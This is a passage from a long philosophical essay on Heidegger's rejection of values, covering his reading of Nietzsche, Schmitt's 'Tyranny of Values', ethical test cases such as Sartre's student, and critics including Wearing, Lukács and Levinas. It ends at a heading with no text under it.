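One of Heidegger's arguments depends on the word "objective". He holds that there is no object without a subject, so someone who proves that values are objective has shown that they are proper objects and has therefore tied them to a subject more firmly than before. But "objective" is ambiguous. It can mean "standing before a subject as an object", while Hartmann uses it to mean "holding regardless of what anyone thinks". The mass of the moon is objective in both senses, and measuring it doesn't make it depend on astronomers. Heidegger would need to show that whatever becomes an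 object owes its standing to a subject. He did believe something like this about the modern age, and in discussing Nietzsche he describes a value as something posited "by a seeing and for a seeing". But that is his account of Nietzsche's concept, which Hartmann did not share.

The other explanation comes from the 1938 appendix. If people turn their needs into goals and then forget having done so, the goals will seem to exist on their own, and a philosopher who tries to prove that they do completes the illusion. Some values, such as the forest's recreation score, probably arose this way. But the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Sailors studied the stars because they needed to find their way, but the stars existed regardless of that need. Hartmann could say that people's needs led them to notice values that already held.

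There is a better version of the reply, although Heidegger never states it. Even if values are objective, the things people care about may not have worth of their own. According to Hartmann, a thing is valuable because it shares in a value, much as a triangle drawn on a blackboard shares in the nature of the triangle. The value is then what matters, and a particular forest or friend is one of its bearers, which another bearer of the same value could replace. A realist of this kind protects values from human opinion but still overlooks the thing itself. She could fairly be said not to know what she was doing, because she set out to defend the forest and ended up defending a value instead.

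This objection has some force against Hartmann, but it doesn't apply to realists who claim less about what values are. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that to call a thing valuable is to say that its other properties give people reasons to admire it, protect it or spend time with it. Its value is not a further property that provides those reasons. On this account, the reasons to admire or protect the forest lie in its age, its quiet and the creatures that live there, so nobody has to look past the forest to a value. Scanlon keeps the word "value" but not the free-standing values that Heidegger found bizarre.

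### A friend in hospital

In "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976), the philosopher Michael Stocker imagines a patient, bored and restless while recovering from a long illness, whom Smith comes to visit. The patient is delighted and tells Smith what a good friend he is. Smith insists that he came because he thought it was his duty, and once the patient realizes he means it, the visit loses much of its point. To adapt the example to Heidegger's argument, suppose that Smith says instead, "Friendship is one of my core values."

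On Heidegger's account, Smith has a value called friendship, and the patient is an occasion for acting on it. Someone else ill on a nearer ward might have served as well. The patient wanted Smith to come because of *him*. Although Smith values him highly, he treats him only as an object of his own valuing, and the patient feels this as a loss of worth. Proving that friendship is an objective value would not help. In Heidegger's alternative, which he calls favouring, Smith would be absorbed in his friend, in how he is sleeping and whether he wants the window open.

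Scanlon and Scheffler would also fault Smith, but for valuing friendship badly. Scanlon points out that a man who betrayed one friend to make several new ones would not show how much he valued friendship. Someone who values it understands that a friend's needs give him reasons to act, and that he should be loyal to this friend instead of trying to increase the amount of friendship in the world. If Smith valued the friendship properly, he would be thinking about the patient and hardly about value. The two accounts therefore agree on what a good visitor is like but disagree about whether he is valuing anything.

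Suppose the good visitor goes home, is offered a job abroad, and decides after some thought that the friendship is worth more to him than the salary. The disagreement matters more here, because he has compared two things and ranked one above the other. Scanlon can say that he has seen correctly how strong his reasons are. Heidegger, if he holds to the claim that every valuing subjectivizes, has to say that the man has made his friend into a mere object of his own assessment, which is hard to believe of someone who has just turned down a job to stay near that friend.

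## Values as conditions set by the will to power

Heidegger can call the man's friend a mere object of assessment only if valuing is always something the valuer does to a thing. He asserts this in the *Letter on "Humanism"* without arguing for it, but he had worked out his reasons earlier, in his lectures on Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). Nietzsche declared that "God is dead", meaning that belief in the Christian God, and in any higher world that gives this one its purpose, had lost its power over how Europeans live. Heidegger thought Nietzsche had seen clearly what a value is, while most people used the word without knowing what they meant by it.

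### Nietzsche's definition of value

Heidegger starts from a note that Nietzsche wrote in 1887–88 and did not publish. After Nietzsche's death, editors printed it as section 715 of *The Will to Power*, which they compiled from his notebooks. The note defines value as a point of view on the conditions under which complex forms of life, which last only for a while, preserve and enhance themselves within "becoming". Heidegger explains this definition phrase by phrase in "The Word of Nietzsche: 'God Is Dead'". His reading can be illustrated with a seventeenth-century trading company that ships pepper and keeps a locked room of sea charts.

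The German for "point of view", *Gesichtspunkt*, can mean the point someone is looking at as well as the place she looks from, and Heidegger stresses the first. A value is what a person has in view when she is aiming at something and must reckon with other things to get it. The company's directors are aiming at pepper, so they have to reckon with reefs, and charts come to matter to them. Heidegger concludes that values "are not antecedently something in themselves". A chart counts because someone with an aim has set it up as what counts. Aims also involve quantity, and Heidegger connects this with another note, in which Nietzsche relates values to a scale of number and measure.

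Nietzsche joins "preservation" and "enhancement" with a hyphen where a reader would expect "and". Heidegger takes this to mean that every value serves both purposes, because a living thing that merely preserves itself is already declining, and nothing can grow without a secure base. A shipping company's charts, for example, keep its present routes safe and also let its captains sail further. Heidegger's own example is living space, which he says a living thing secures only as a means to growth, never as a goal. This can't have sounded neutral in Germany in 1943, since the Nazis used the term "living space" to justify conquest.

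The "complex forms" include institutions as well as organisms. Heidegger lists art, the state, religion, science and society as centres of rule that take shape for a time. He then says that "becoming", "life", "being" and "will to power" are all Nietzsche's words for what everything fundamentally is, which is the step his critics dispute most. On Heidegger's reading, the note defines values as conditions that the will to power sets for itself.

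The directors value their charts, and the mapmaker's care in drawing them, only as such a condition. A beautiful survey of a coast where nobody trades is worth nothing to them. If leaking false charts to a rival would protect their route, they would value those charts more than accurate ones. And if the company gave up pepper for inland mining, the charts would be worthless to them.

### What the will needs

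Heidegger argues that for Nietzsche, to will is to command, and a commander must first command himself. Even a servant wills to be master of something beneath him, as Nietzsche writes in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. Heidegger rejects the common reading of "will to power" as the desire of someone who lacks power, because it treats the will to power as a psychological state that some people are in. Power must also keep increasing, since it weakens as soon as it stops. So whoever wills power must both hold on to the level he has reached and look beyond it. Heidegger thinks this double need explains why there are values at all.

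He illustrates this with truth and art, which many people would call valuable for their own sake. Heidegger says that truth in Nietzsche's sense is whatever the will fixes in place so that it can rely on it, as the company relies on its charts, and no longer the agreement of a judgment with its object. Art is whatever opens up new possibilities, and Nietzsche counts the Prussian officer corps and the Jesuit order as works of art without an artist. For the trading company, art would be the plan for a voyage beyond the known map. Nietzsche concludes that art is worth more than truth because growth matters more than security.

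Nietzsche treats justice the same way. In a note of 1883 he defines right as "the will to eternalize a momentary power relation", and in another from the following year he writes that a ruler first gains superior strength and only afterwards establishes "justice", measuring things by his own standard. Heidegger tells his readers to set aside Christian, bourgeois and socialist ideas of justice here. He also extends the point to Descartes, who looked for something absolutely certain on which to build knowledge. If Nietzsche is right, Descartes had already decided that certainty was worth having, so the question of value comes before the question of what anyone can know.

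This is Heidegger's answer to Rickert and Hartmann, who held that values are valid whether or not anyone values them. On Nietzsche's account, people who believe this have lost sight of the will that set the values. But this shows that values depend on a will only if everything is will to power, and Heidegger gives Rickert no reason to accept that premise. The philosophers of value also did not get their concept from Nietzsche, since Lotze and Windelband were using it before he wrote his note. Heidegger does not quite deny this, since he says only that Nietzsche's writings made talk of values popular. He would have to say that Nietzsche revealed what Lotze and Windelband were already doing, and that claim needs an argument about their work.

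### Why new values do not end nihilism

Nietzsche used "nihilism" for the process in which the highest values lose their value. He thought most attempts to escape it made it worse. Someone who has lost his faith may turn to socialism, a doctrine of universal happiness or Wagner's operas (all Nietzsche's examples), putting a new ideal where God used to be and expecting it to judge and console him from above. Nietzsche called this "incomplete nihilism". To complete it, people would have to give up the idea that values come from above and knowingly set new ones out of life itself. He believed that this would also overcome nihilism, and he called the kind of humanity capable of it the "overman". Heidegger points out that the name doesn't refer to an exceptional individual or justify "the frenzy of self-will".

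Heidegger replies that Nietzsche's supposed overcoming of nihilism is "the consummation of nihilism". If everything counts only as a condition that the will sets, then so does being, and Nietzsche does treat what is lasting and stable, which he calls "being", as a value that the will needs for its own security. Earlier metaphysicians had neglected the question of being. Now the question looks settled, because people believe they have given being the highest honour by making it a value, so nobody asks about it any more. Heidegger answers the question of what is happening to being with "*Mit dem Sein ist es nichts*", which is colloquial German for "it comes to nothing" and also hints that being has become nothing.

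Heidegger concedes that Nietzsche overcame nihilism as Nietzsche defined it, because the values that had collapsed now have a new source. Heidegger's objection depends on his own definition, in which nihilism is the forgetting of being. Readers who don't think anything terrible follows from forgetting being so far have no reason to think Nietzsche failed.

### From Plato's Good to Nietzsche's values

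Heidegger's claim that Nietzsche *completes* something depends on a history. In the 1935 lectures, Heidegger described nineteenth-century philosophers turning to values after Kant's "ought" lost its basis in reason. In the last of the Nietzsche courses, "European Nihilism" (1940), he instead traces the idea of a condition.

This history begins in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates compares the Good to the sun. The sun lets things be seen and grow, and the Good lets them be known and be what they are. Heidegger reads *agathon*, the Greek word for "good", as what makes a thing fit to be what it is. Being therefore already depends on a condition that makes it possible, but this condition is not yet a value, because nobody sets it. Descartes then identifies what is real with what a subject can represent with certainty. Kant argues that the conditions under which anything can be an object of experience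 come from the knowing subject. For example, whatever happens must have a cause if we are to experience it as an event. In the last stage, Nietzsche's, the conditions come from a will, which can replace them when they stop serving it. In *The End of Philosophy*, a collection of his later notes on the history of metaphysics, Heidegger writes that being itself finally becomes "a mere 'value'", and that value is then "a condition of the will".

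Historians can confirm parts of the later stretch of Heidegger's history, including Lotze's motives for turning to values. Brobjer (2024), in *Nietzsche's Revaluation of All Values*, also thinks Heidegger was right to put value at the centre of Nietzsche's work, since the revaluation is arguably Nietzsche's most important theme. The beginning of the history, Heidegger's reading of Plato, is much more doubtful. Gerhard Krüger, a philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, replied that Plato had not forgotten being. *Gerhard Krügers Platonic critique of Martin Heidegger* (2022) presents Krüger's Plato as opening up new ways of thinking about being. Heidegger's translation of *agathon* also removes most of what Plato says about goodness. In the *Republic*, every soul pursues the Good and does everything for its sake, which makes the Good sound more like something worth loving than a condition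 of possibility.

The history also leaves out economics, where people spoke of value long before Lotze. An explanation of why modern people rank and compare what matters to them might well begin with markets. Heidegger hardly considers this, although it would support his suspicion that values go together with reckoning.

Reiner Schürmann partly defends Heidegger in *Heidegger On Being And Acting*. He explains that Heidegger traces Nietzsche's metaphysics backwards, and compares this with the Spanish conquest of Peru. Nobody in Cuzco could have predicted that the Inca order would turn into the colonial one, although the continuity between them is obvious in retrospect. On this reading, Heidegger never claims that Plato caused people to think in values or that this was inevitable, so it is no objection that Plato had no such intention. But patterns that appear only in hindsight are easy to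 find, and another historian could start from Adam Smith and find a different one.

### Schmitt and the war of values

Heidegger's lectures on value were also political. In 1935 he complained that the works being peddled as the philosophy of National Socialism, fished from the troubled waters of "values" and "totalities", had nothing to do with the "inner truth and greatness" of the movement. He kept the sentence when he printed the lectures in 1953, and the young Jürgen Habermas attacked him for it in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. That September the jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) wrote to a former student that the newspaper had started a "kind of Veit-Harlan affair against Heidegger".

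Schmitt had been one of the leading lawyers of the Nazi state, and Veit Harlan had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* (1940). Zeitlin (2020), in *Indirection and the Rhetoric of Tyranny*, recounts the legal dispute over Harlan's new films. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg press officer, called for a boycott of them. Harlan's producers sued and won, since courts had cleared Harlan of any crime. Lüth appealed, and in January 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in his favor. The judges reasoned that the basic rights in the West German constitution form an "objective order of values", which governs disputes between citizens as well as those with the state. Lüth's freedom of speech therefore protected him from the producers' claim.

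Schmitt attacked this reasoning in October 1959, in a lecture to an invited seminar at Ebrach, which he printed the next year as *The Tyranny of Values* in an edition of 200 copies. He quotes at length the passage in which Heidegger calls value the positivistic substitute for the metaphysical, and says that Heidegger has placed the philosophy of value correctly. Then, arguing as a lawyer, he notes that people say persons have dignity and things have value. They also say that values hold, not that they exist, and he infers that a value is nothing until somebody enforces it. On his account, people exercise virtues and apply norms, but values "are set down and imposed".

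Schmitt thinks the sociologist Max Weber gave the most honest answer to the question of who sets values, which is that each individual does, in complete freedom. Everyone then has values to impose, with no standard for settling the conflicts. Schmitt writes that this leads to a war of all against all that makes Hobbes's murderous state of nature look like an idyll. Scheler and Hartmann tried to avoid this by ranking values objectively. In Schmitt's view they failed, because even the highest value holds only for something or for someone. The title of his essay, "The Tyranny of Values," comes from Hartmann, who had warned that any value that gains power over a person tends to become the sole tyrant of his whole moral outlook.

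Schmitt, not Heidegger, concludes that posited values must conflict. Heidegger does speak of a coming struggle for dominion over the earth, but he attributes it to the will to power itself and not to a clash of people's convictions. Schmitt's conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise that values hold only because people make them hold. A ceasefire, too, holds only because both armies keep to it, and it stops the fighting. To reach war, Schmitt has to add that people want to impose their values on others who reject them. Many do, but then the cause is their intolerance, and people fought religious wars long before anyone spoke of values. *Norms Without Values*, a philosophical critique of his essay, traces his conclusion to two assumptions, that human beings are dangerous and selfish and that value depends on their will. Its other main point, which Scheler had already made against Weber,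 is that giving up objective values leaves nothing to protect people from arbitrary decisions. Schmitt once hoped to base norms on the decision of a sovereign, but he came to see that this was not enough.

Schmitt wanted the state to provide a legal order that does not impose values on individuals. An essay in *American Affairs* notes that he had criticized this kind of neutral order in the 1920s. Zeitlin thinks Schmitt plainly changed his position because he wanted a complete amnesty for Nazi criminals. Schmitt had been calling for one in anonymous articles since 1949, and Zeitlin reads *The Tyranny of Values* as a continuation of that campaign. Near its end Schmitt discusses a 1920 tract in which a lawyer and a doctor recommended killing people they judged "unworthy of life". The tract looks like his best evidence for where ranking by value can lead, but he adds that it would be despicable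 to hold the two men responsible for what happened twenty years later. In 1964 the philosopher Karl Löwith, whom the Nazis had driven out of his university post and into exile, criticized Schmitt in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. Zeitlin shows that Schmitt's published answer echoed the racial vocabulary of his own pamphlets from the 1930s.

Schmitt's motives don't refute his argument, but it has a fault that suited them. If calling something evil is only a way of imposing one's values, then Lüth and Harlan were just two men pressing their preferences, and Lüth was the aggressor because he called for the boycott. This leaves out that Harlan had made a film that the regime showed to SS officers and concentration camp guards. Heidegger's objection to values does not commit him to this result, because he also says that things have a worth of their own, a claim Schmitt dropped.

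### Objections to Heidegger's Nietzsche

Heidegger relied heavily on notebooks that Nietzsche chose not to publish. He quoted them from an edition that Nietzsche's sister supervised, and he treated *The Will to Power* as the plan of a masterpiece. Nietzsche had announced such a book but gave it up in 1888. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. The material has played a part in Nietzsche studies "out of proportion to its importance", according to *The Revaluation* (2019), a chapter on Nietzsche's last years, but Brobjer stresses that Nietzsche regarded the projected work as his most important.

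The objection is stronger against some of Heidegger's claims than others. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, which Nietzsche published, he supposes that the whole world is will to power and asks what would follow. The unqualified statement that will to power is the innermost essence of being comes from a note. But the claim that value depends on valuing is also in the published work. Zarathustra teaches that to esteem is to create, and that without esteeming "the nut of existence would be hollow". So Heidegger did not need section 715 for that part of his argument.

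Wolfgang Müller-Lauter, a German Nietzsche scholar, raised a different objection in a long essay of 1974. Heidegger speaks of *the* will to power, as if it were one principle underlying everything, like Plato's Good or the medieval God. In *Nietzschego nauka o woli mocy (2)* (Müller-Lauter, 2000), the Polish version of the essay's second part, he argues that for Nietzsche there are many wills to power in one world. Every being is a centre of rule made up of ranked quanta of power. Each human drive is itself a will to power, and drives combine to resist other groups of drives, so the balance between them keeps shifting. On this reading, there is no single will behind the drives that sets values for itself.

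The note that Heidegger built on supports Müller-Lauter. In it, Nietzsche says that no lasting ultimate units exist, "no atoms, no monads", and that the centres of rule are always multiplicities. Heidegger quotes the remark about these centres but omits the one about multiplicities, and he explains the will to power with the help of Leibniz, whose philosophy is about monads.

Heidegger could still reply that to say everything consists of many wills to power is to answer the question of what everything is, and giving such an answer is what he means by metaphysics. By that standard Democritus was a metaphysician too, although he believed in many atoms. Müller-Lauter's reading is a stronger objection to the idea that the will sets values in order to secure itself, because a shifting alliance of drives has no settled self to secure. It does not challenge the idea that values are conditions for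 whatever sets them, and the conflict that Schmitt predicted is easier to explain if there are many wills.

Another complaint is that Heidegger makes valuing sound like assessing what already exists, when Nietzsche thought of it as creation. D. J. Detmer made a version of this argument in a 1989 article, which Çiçek (2023) translated into Turkish in *Heidegger ve Nietzsche’de Değerlere Göre Düşünme*. Detmer points out that Nietzsche agrees with Heidegger about the shabby origin of present-day values, but attributes the shabbiness to a nihilistic age and wants philosophers to create better values. Nietzsche also thinks that nobody can live without evaluating. Detmer takes Heidegger as an example, since "blasphemy" is not a neutral word, and neither is "idle talk", his term in *Being and Time* for passing on what one has not understood.

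Detmer ends by treating Nietzsche and Heidegger as complementary, and compares their advice to two ways of holding a live bird. Nietzsche would tell you to hold it tightly so that it can't fly off, and Heidegger would tell you not to crush it. Nietzsche's advice suits an adolescent trying to get free of controlling parents, and Heidegger's suits the parents. This is sensible, but Heidegger would not accept the role Detmer gives him, because he thought that people who see the bird as something to hold have already misunderstood it, however loosely they hold it.

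Heidegger did not ignore creation, since he reports that art is Nietzsche's highest value. But he explains art as what spurs the will on to more power, so his criticism depends on what "power" covers. Suppose some children invent a game. Winning matters because they have decided that it does, and they aren't securing a position or preparing to extend one. Nietzsche could say that they are exercising their strength, and that this is will to power too. But then saying that values serve power is no longer much of a criticism. If "power" instead means mastery over things and people, as Heidegger's warnings about dominion over the earth require, then the children value something that doesn't serve it.

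### What survives if his Nietzsche is wrong

The argument in *Being and Time* against adding values to bare things is unaffected, because Heidegger made it before he took much interest in Nietzsche. *Heidegger's Nietzsche* finds only three references to Nietzsche in *Being and Time*, none of them to *The Will to Power*.

The definition of values as conditions still describes one way of valuing things. A firm may value honesty because customers come back to honest firms, and a government may value the arts because they bring in tourists. One can usually tell whether something is valued in this way by asking what would happen if the purpose lapsed. If the firm would start lying once it had a monopoly, it valued honesty only as a condition of its success. Heidegger never raised this question about AI, but it can also be put to anyone who wants AI systems to hold human values as a means of keeping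 people safe and in charge.

A version of Heidegger's claim that new values cannot end nihilism holds even without reference to being. A man who has come to think that nothing matters might resolve that his garden will matter to him from now on. When he asks himself on a bad February morning why he should go out and dig, he can answer only that he decided to, and he knows he could decide otherwise. That is poor support if he needed the garden to matter because nothing else did. Nietzsche would say that a strong person can bind himself as he does when he makes a promise, and some people manage this. But most promises are made to somebody, and that person's claim on the promiser is part of what holds him to his word. The man may do better if he comes to care about the pear trees, which need pruning whatever he has resolved.

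Heidegger's claim that *everyone* who speaks of values takes part in the will to power, however, fails. He needed it to show that even pious or affectionate valuing subjectivizes what it values, but he reached it only by reading Nietzsche's definition into other people's words. Without it, Hartmann may still be wrong about values, but he is not unknowingly a Nietzschean. Babich (1993), in *A musical retrieve of Heidegger, Nietzsche, and technology*, thinks the mistake hurt Heidegger's own work, because his "stylized, hermetic reading" of the will to power closes off his questions about technology. Others hold that he was describing the technological age under Nietzsche's name, rather than Nietzsche himself. If so, the evidence has to come from how governments, companies and laboratories now treat the things they call values, not from Nietzsche's notebooks.

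## What guides action if not values, and the objection that nothing does

If people should stop treating what matters to them as values, they need some other way of deciding what to do. Soon after *Being and Time* appeared, a young friend asked Heidegger, "When are you going to write an ethics?" He never wrote one, but he recounts the question in the *Letter on "Humanism"* because Beaufret had asked him how the study of being relates to a possible ethics. He grants that people long for rules, and more so as technology comes to organize their lives. In the *Pathmarks* translation, he says they should "certainly" preserve the bonds that still hold them together, however weak. But he doesn't think this excuses anyone from asking about being, and he offers four ideas that are meant to be more fundamental than rules.

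### A student's choice

Sartre's 1945 lecture contains a good case to test them on. During the German occupation of France, one of his students had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving for England to join the Free French. The Germans had killed the student's older brother in 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived only for him. Sartre thought that neither Christian teaching, nor Kant, nor the student's own feelings could settle the matter. He told the student that he was free and had to invent his own answer.

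Heidegger would reject this advice, because he thinks human beings do not decide how things show up for them. They find themselves among things that already make sense, and their task, he writes in *Pathmarks*, is "finding what is fitting in their essence". He calls the human being "the shepherd of being", who looks after a flock he did not make, unlike a lord who does as he likes with what he owns. This describes the student better than Sartre does, because the student was torn by claims that his mother and his country had on him before he chose anything. But the shepherd guards *being*, and neither the mother nor France is being. The student can learn from Heidegger that he shouldn't think of himself as the source of everything that matters, and he still has to decide whether to leave.

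The second idea is dwelling. Heraclitus's saying *ethos anthropoi daimon* is usually translated as "a man's character is his daimon", or guiding spirit. Heidegger objects that *ethos* first meant the place where someone lives. He retells Aristotle's story of strangers who came to see Heraclitus and hesitated when they found him warming himself at a stove. Heraclitus told them to come in, since there were gods there too. Heidegger thinks they had hoped to catch him deep in thought and were disappointed to find a cold man who wasn't even baking bread. He takes the story to mean that people meet what is most extraordinary in the ordinary place where they live. He says that thinking about that place is already an "originary ethics", older than the subject Plato's school taught as ethics.

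He also says that Sophocles' tragedies preserve *ethos* better than Aristotle's lectures on ethics do. In *Antigone*, the king forbids anyone to bury Antigone's brother, who died attacking the city. She buries him anyway, acting as his sister and without consulting a list of values. The play supports Heidegger's view that people often act from where they belong. But the king belongs somewhere too, in the city her brother attacked. Sartre's student belongs both to his mother's household and to a defeated country, so the idea of dwelling explains why his choice is painful but doesn't help him make it.

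### Rules that nobody made, and letting be

Antigone says that the laws she obeys are not of today or yesterday and that nobody knows where they came from. Heidegger similarly connects *nomos*, the Greek word for law, with *nemein*, to assign, and claims that directives can bind people only if being assigns them. Otherwise, he writes in *Pathmarks*, law is "merely something fabricated by human reason". He is right that a rule gives weak support if the person following it can repeal it at will. But other people can also make a rule binding. People invented the rule about which side of the road to drive on, and a driver still has to keep it because he could kill someone if he didn't.

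A worse problem is that Heidegger doesn't say how anyone could recognize an assignment from being. Antigone is certain of hers, but fanatics are certain of theirs too. If the student woke one morning convinced that he had to go to England, he could not tell whether being had assigned him this or he just wanted to get away from home.

Heidegger's fourth idea, letting be, offers more practical help. In "On the Essence of Truth", a lecture he first gave in 1930, he says that to let a thing be is to engage with it so that it can show itself as what it is, not to neglect it or be indifferent to it. A gardener who lets a rose be still waters and prunes it, but she doesn't wire the petals into a shape she prefers. *Being and Time* similarly distinguishes "leaping in", or taking over another person's problem, which can leave that person dependent, from "leaping ahead", or helping the person to take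 it on. So if the student stays, he should not try to manage his mother's grief for her, and if she can let him go, she will be helping him too. This is good advice on how to treat people, but letting be does not tell the gardener to favor the rose over the aphids she must kill to protect it.

Heidegger did not mean to settle such questions. In *Contributions to Philosophy*, a private manuscript of the late 1930s that Wearing quotes, he says that people can shelter truth "thoughtfully or poetically, or by building, leading, sacrificing, suffering, rejoicing". Wearing infers that how people act, and whether they respond to being, matters much more than what they do.

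The student's case doesn't count against Heidegger alone, since philosophers of value can't settle it either. Hartmann would have told the student that loyalty and courage are both values and that they sometimes conflict. An easier case is a fairer test. Suppose a Jewish neighbour knocks at the student's door one night and asks him to hide her from the police. Any account of how to live ought to provide some reason why he should let her in.

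Part of Heidegger's account explains the case of Le Chambon well. People in this French village sheltered thousands of refugees, many of them Jews. In *Lest Innocent Blood Be Shed* (1979), the philosopher Philip Hallie describes how the villagers were puzzled when he praised their goodness, because they thought they had only done what needed doing. They saw someone at the door who needed to come in, and did not derive their response from a value. This is close to what Heidegger means by finding what is fitting. But the person at the door made it fitting to let them in, and Heidegger says remarkably little about such people.

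### Wearing's objection

Wearing argues that the problem goes beyond silence, because Heidegger moves responsibility for evil away from the people who do it and gives up the moral ideas anyone would need to resist it.

Wearing's evidence begins with a few lines near the end of the Letter, where Heidegger writes that the essence of evil lies in "the malice of rage", which occurs in being itself, and not in the mere baseness of human action. To interpret this, Wearing turns to a dialogue that Heidegger wrote in May 1945, as the war in Europe ended, between an older and a younger German in a Russian prison camp. They speak of a "devastation" that has turned the world into a desert, in which nothing can emerge and unfold of itself. It is more than the ruined cities and the dead. It has been eating away at the earth for centuries, and they see the World War as only a consequence of it. Human beings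 keep it going, but it comes from being, and so it is "an event that prevails outside of human guilt and atonement".

The two men therefore reject a moral response to the devastation, and Wearing finds three reasons in what they say. First, moral judgment applies to agents, and being is not an agent. Second, moral judgment cannot lessen the evil. Third, it makes things worse, because people who pursue progress, equal opportunity and the welfare of all workers devote everything to these goals and stop noticing the devastation. The younger man says that the devastation reigns precisely "where human rights are respected, where civil order is maintained". People can only wait and prepare themselves for another relation to being.

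Wearing raises two objections. The first is that if extermination camps and charters of rights both come from the same devastation, the devastation can't explain why a society ends up with one or the other. Heidegger might say that he is doing philosophy and doesn't have to give a historical explanation. Wearing answers that Heidegger does compete with historians. In the Letter, for example, he says that the alienation Marx described has its roots in the "homelessness" of modern human beings, by which he means their distance from being. A factory worker who wants to know why her work feels alien to her can learn from Marx about wages and who owns the machines. Heidegger claims to have found a deeper cause, but he leaves out the conditions that she might be able to change.

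The second objection, a moral one, is that someone who thinks rights and welfare disguise the real evil will find it hard to say why a country with rights is better than one with camps. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger called mechanized agriculture "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. Wearing accepts that Heidegger means both belong to the essence of technology, not that they are morally equal. But he replies that this is a poor defence of a philosopher who has given up the means of saying how they differ. In private notes from the 1940s, Heidegger writes of the regime's "atrocities" and of Hitler's "criminal madness", but he also asks whether the Germans' failure to understand their own destiny might be a more essential guilt, one that could not be measured by the gas chambers.

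Defenders can point out that Heidegger forbids moral judgment of the *devastation*, not of the men who ran the camps, and Wearing concedes that the first prohibition does not entail the second. But Heidegger had many chances to say that people are to blame for murder even though no one is to blame for being, and he didn't. In his last interview, with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, he declined to "preach and to impose moral judgment" because he thought it contrary to the task of thinking.

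A reader can reject Heidegger's history of being, including its claim that evil comes from being, and still agree that calling a friend a value makes him an entry on a scale. She could still condemn everything she condemned before, because words such as "cruel" and "betrayal" describe what someone did to someone else, and nobody needs a theory of value to use them. The problem lies in Heidegger's treatment of human rights, where he suspects people of setting up their own goals and then bowing to them, as he did in his 1938 account of values. The United Nations' Universal Declaration of 1948 doesn't fit this suspicion. Its preamble refers to *recognizing* an inherent dignity in every member of the human family, so its drafters presented themselves as acknowledging a worth, which they then asked governments to protect.

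### Lukács, Levinas and Scott

The Hungarian Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács had reached a similar verdict within a few years of the Letter. In *Heidegger Redivivus*, Lukács (1951) calls Heidegger's philosophy "pre-fascist", meaning that Heidegger helped to create an intellectual climate in which some educated Germans joined Hitler eagerly and others had almost nothing to resist him with. He does not mean that Heidegger's thought is simply the same as Hitler's.

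Lukács criticizes a sentence in the Letter where Heidegger says that young Germans who knew Hölderlin's poetry, when they faced death, lived and thought something other than what the public took to be the typical German attitude. Lukács observes that these young men were soldiers in Hitler's army and, at best, witnesses to robbery and murder. He says Heidegger's sentence gives them a "moral and philosophical incognito", an inner life so deep that nobody can judge it by what they did. He takes from Dostoevsky the general point that the loftier a moral principle is, the less it can settle how anyone should behave.

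Heidegger doesn't say that knowing Hölderlin excuses a soldier, so Lukács reads a good deal into him here. Lukács's general point is still strong, and the four ideas above support it. His own remedy is less convincing. He judges capitalism, however cruel, by its place in the advance from feudalism to socialism, and people who think that way have also excused crimes because history supposedly required them.

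Emmanuel Levinas, who had studied with Heidegger in Freiburg and lost most of his family in the Holocaust, made a simpler objection. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961) he argues that Heidegger puts the relation to being before the relation to another person. For Levinas, someone's face makes a demand on me before I have understood anything about her being. This describes the neighbour at the door more directly than anything in the Letter does. Heidegger could answer that a person has to make sense to me as a person before she can ask anything of me, and he may well be right. But something can come first in an explanation without being more important, and Heidegger tends to treat the two as the same, as when he writes that what matters is "not the human being simply as such".

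Charles Scott, an American philosopher who owes a great deal to Heidegger, is more hesitant. In *"All Truth"—Is That Not a Compound Lie?*, a chapter of his book *The Question of Ethics*, he credits Heidegger with showing how to interrupt an ethos, the values and habits that people share. This can reveal some of the suffering that these habits cause and hide. Rules about whom one may marry, for example, can look like mere decency to everyone except the people they hurt. But Scott worries that Heidegger then closes off this possibility. The Letter moves towards a serenity in which nothing in everyday life has any special importance, and Scott finds that the thought of being is "often closer to a way of praying" than to the life of bodies. He asks whether this makes suffering bodies secondary, and whether Heidegger is readier to hear spiritual anguish than the cry of someone who is starving.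 He answers, "I am not sure," and the dialogue of 1945 makes it hard to be much more confident.

### 1933 and 1935

Heidegger's own conduct is the best-documented case of his ideas being applied to a concrete choice. In November 1933, as rector, he told the students of Freiburg not to let doctrines and "ideas" be the rules of their lives. He said that the Führer alone was the present and future German reality and its law. As in the Letter thirteen years later, the law binds because people receive it and not because they reason it out, but in 1933 he was sure that Hitler was the one delivering it.

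Heidegger resigned as rector in April 1934 but stayed in the party. In a lecture in the summer of 1935, he mocked the Nazi philosophers' "values" and praised the movement's "inner truth and greatness" in a single sentence, which Habermas attacked in 1953. The printed version includes a parenthesis explaining this greatness as the encounter between global technology and modern humanity. Heidegger later said the parenthesis was in his manuscript but he had not read it aloud. Most scholars think he added it for the book, and the manuscript page is missing.

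The sentence shows that in 1935 Heidegger attacked value-thinking from within the movement, believing that its official philosophers had misunderstood it. It also refutes any suggestion that people who give up talking of values are safer from such movements. By then the regime had opened concentration camps and dismissed Jewish civil servants, yet Heidegger could still appeal to a truth he considered too deep for these facts to affect. Lukács's "incognito" fits this case better than it fits the soldiers.

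It does not show that the argument against values is Nazi in origin or that it is false. Heidegger was already criticizing Windelband and Rickert early in 1919, before Hitler had entered politics. The men he mocked in 1935 themselves spoke of values, and Bruno Bauch, a philosopher of value from Rickert's circle, welcomed the Nazi regime, so believing in objective values evidently did not keep people from supporting it either.

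By 1946 Heidegger had changed his mind about nationalism, at least in his writing. He says in the Letter that every nationalism is a form of subjectivism, in which a people puts itself at the centre of things as a single self would. But he adds that internationalism only expands nationalism into a system. As with rights and devastation, he finds the same error in both and does not say which he would rather live under.

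### Whether he readmits what he rejects

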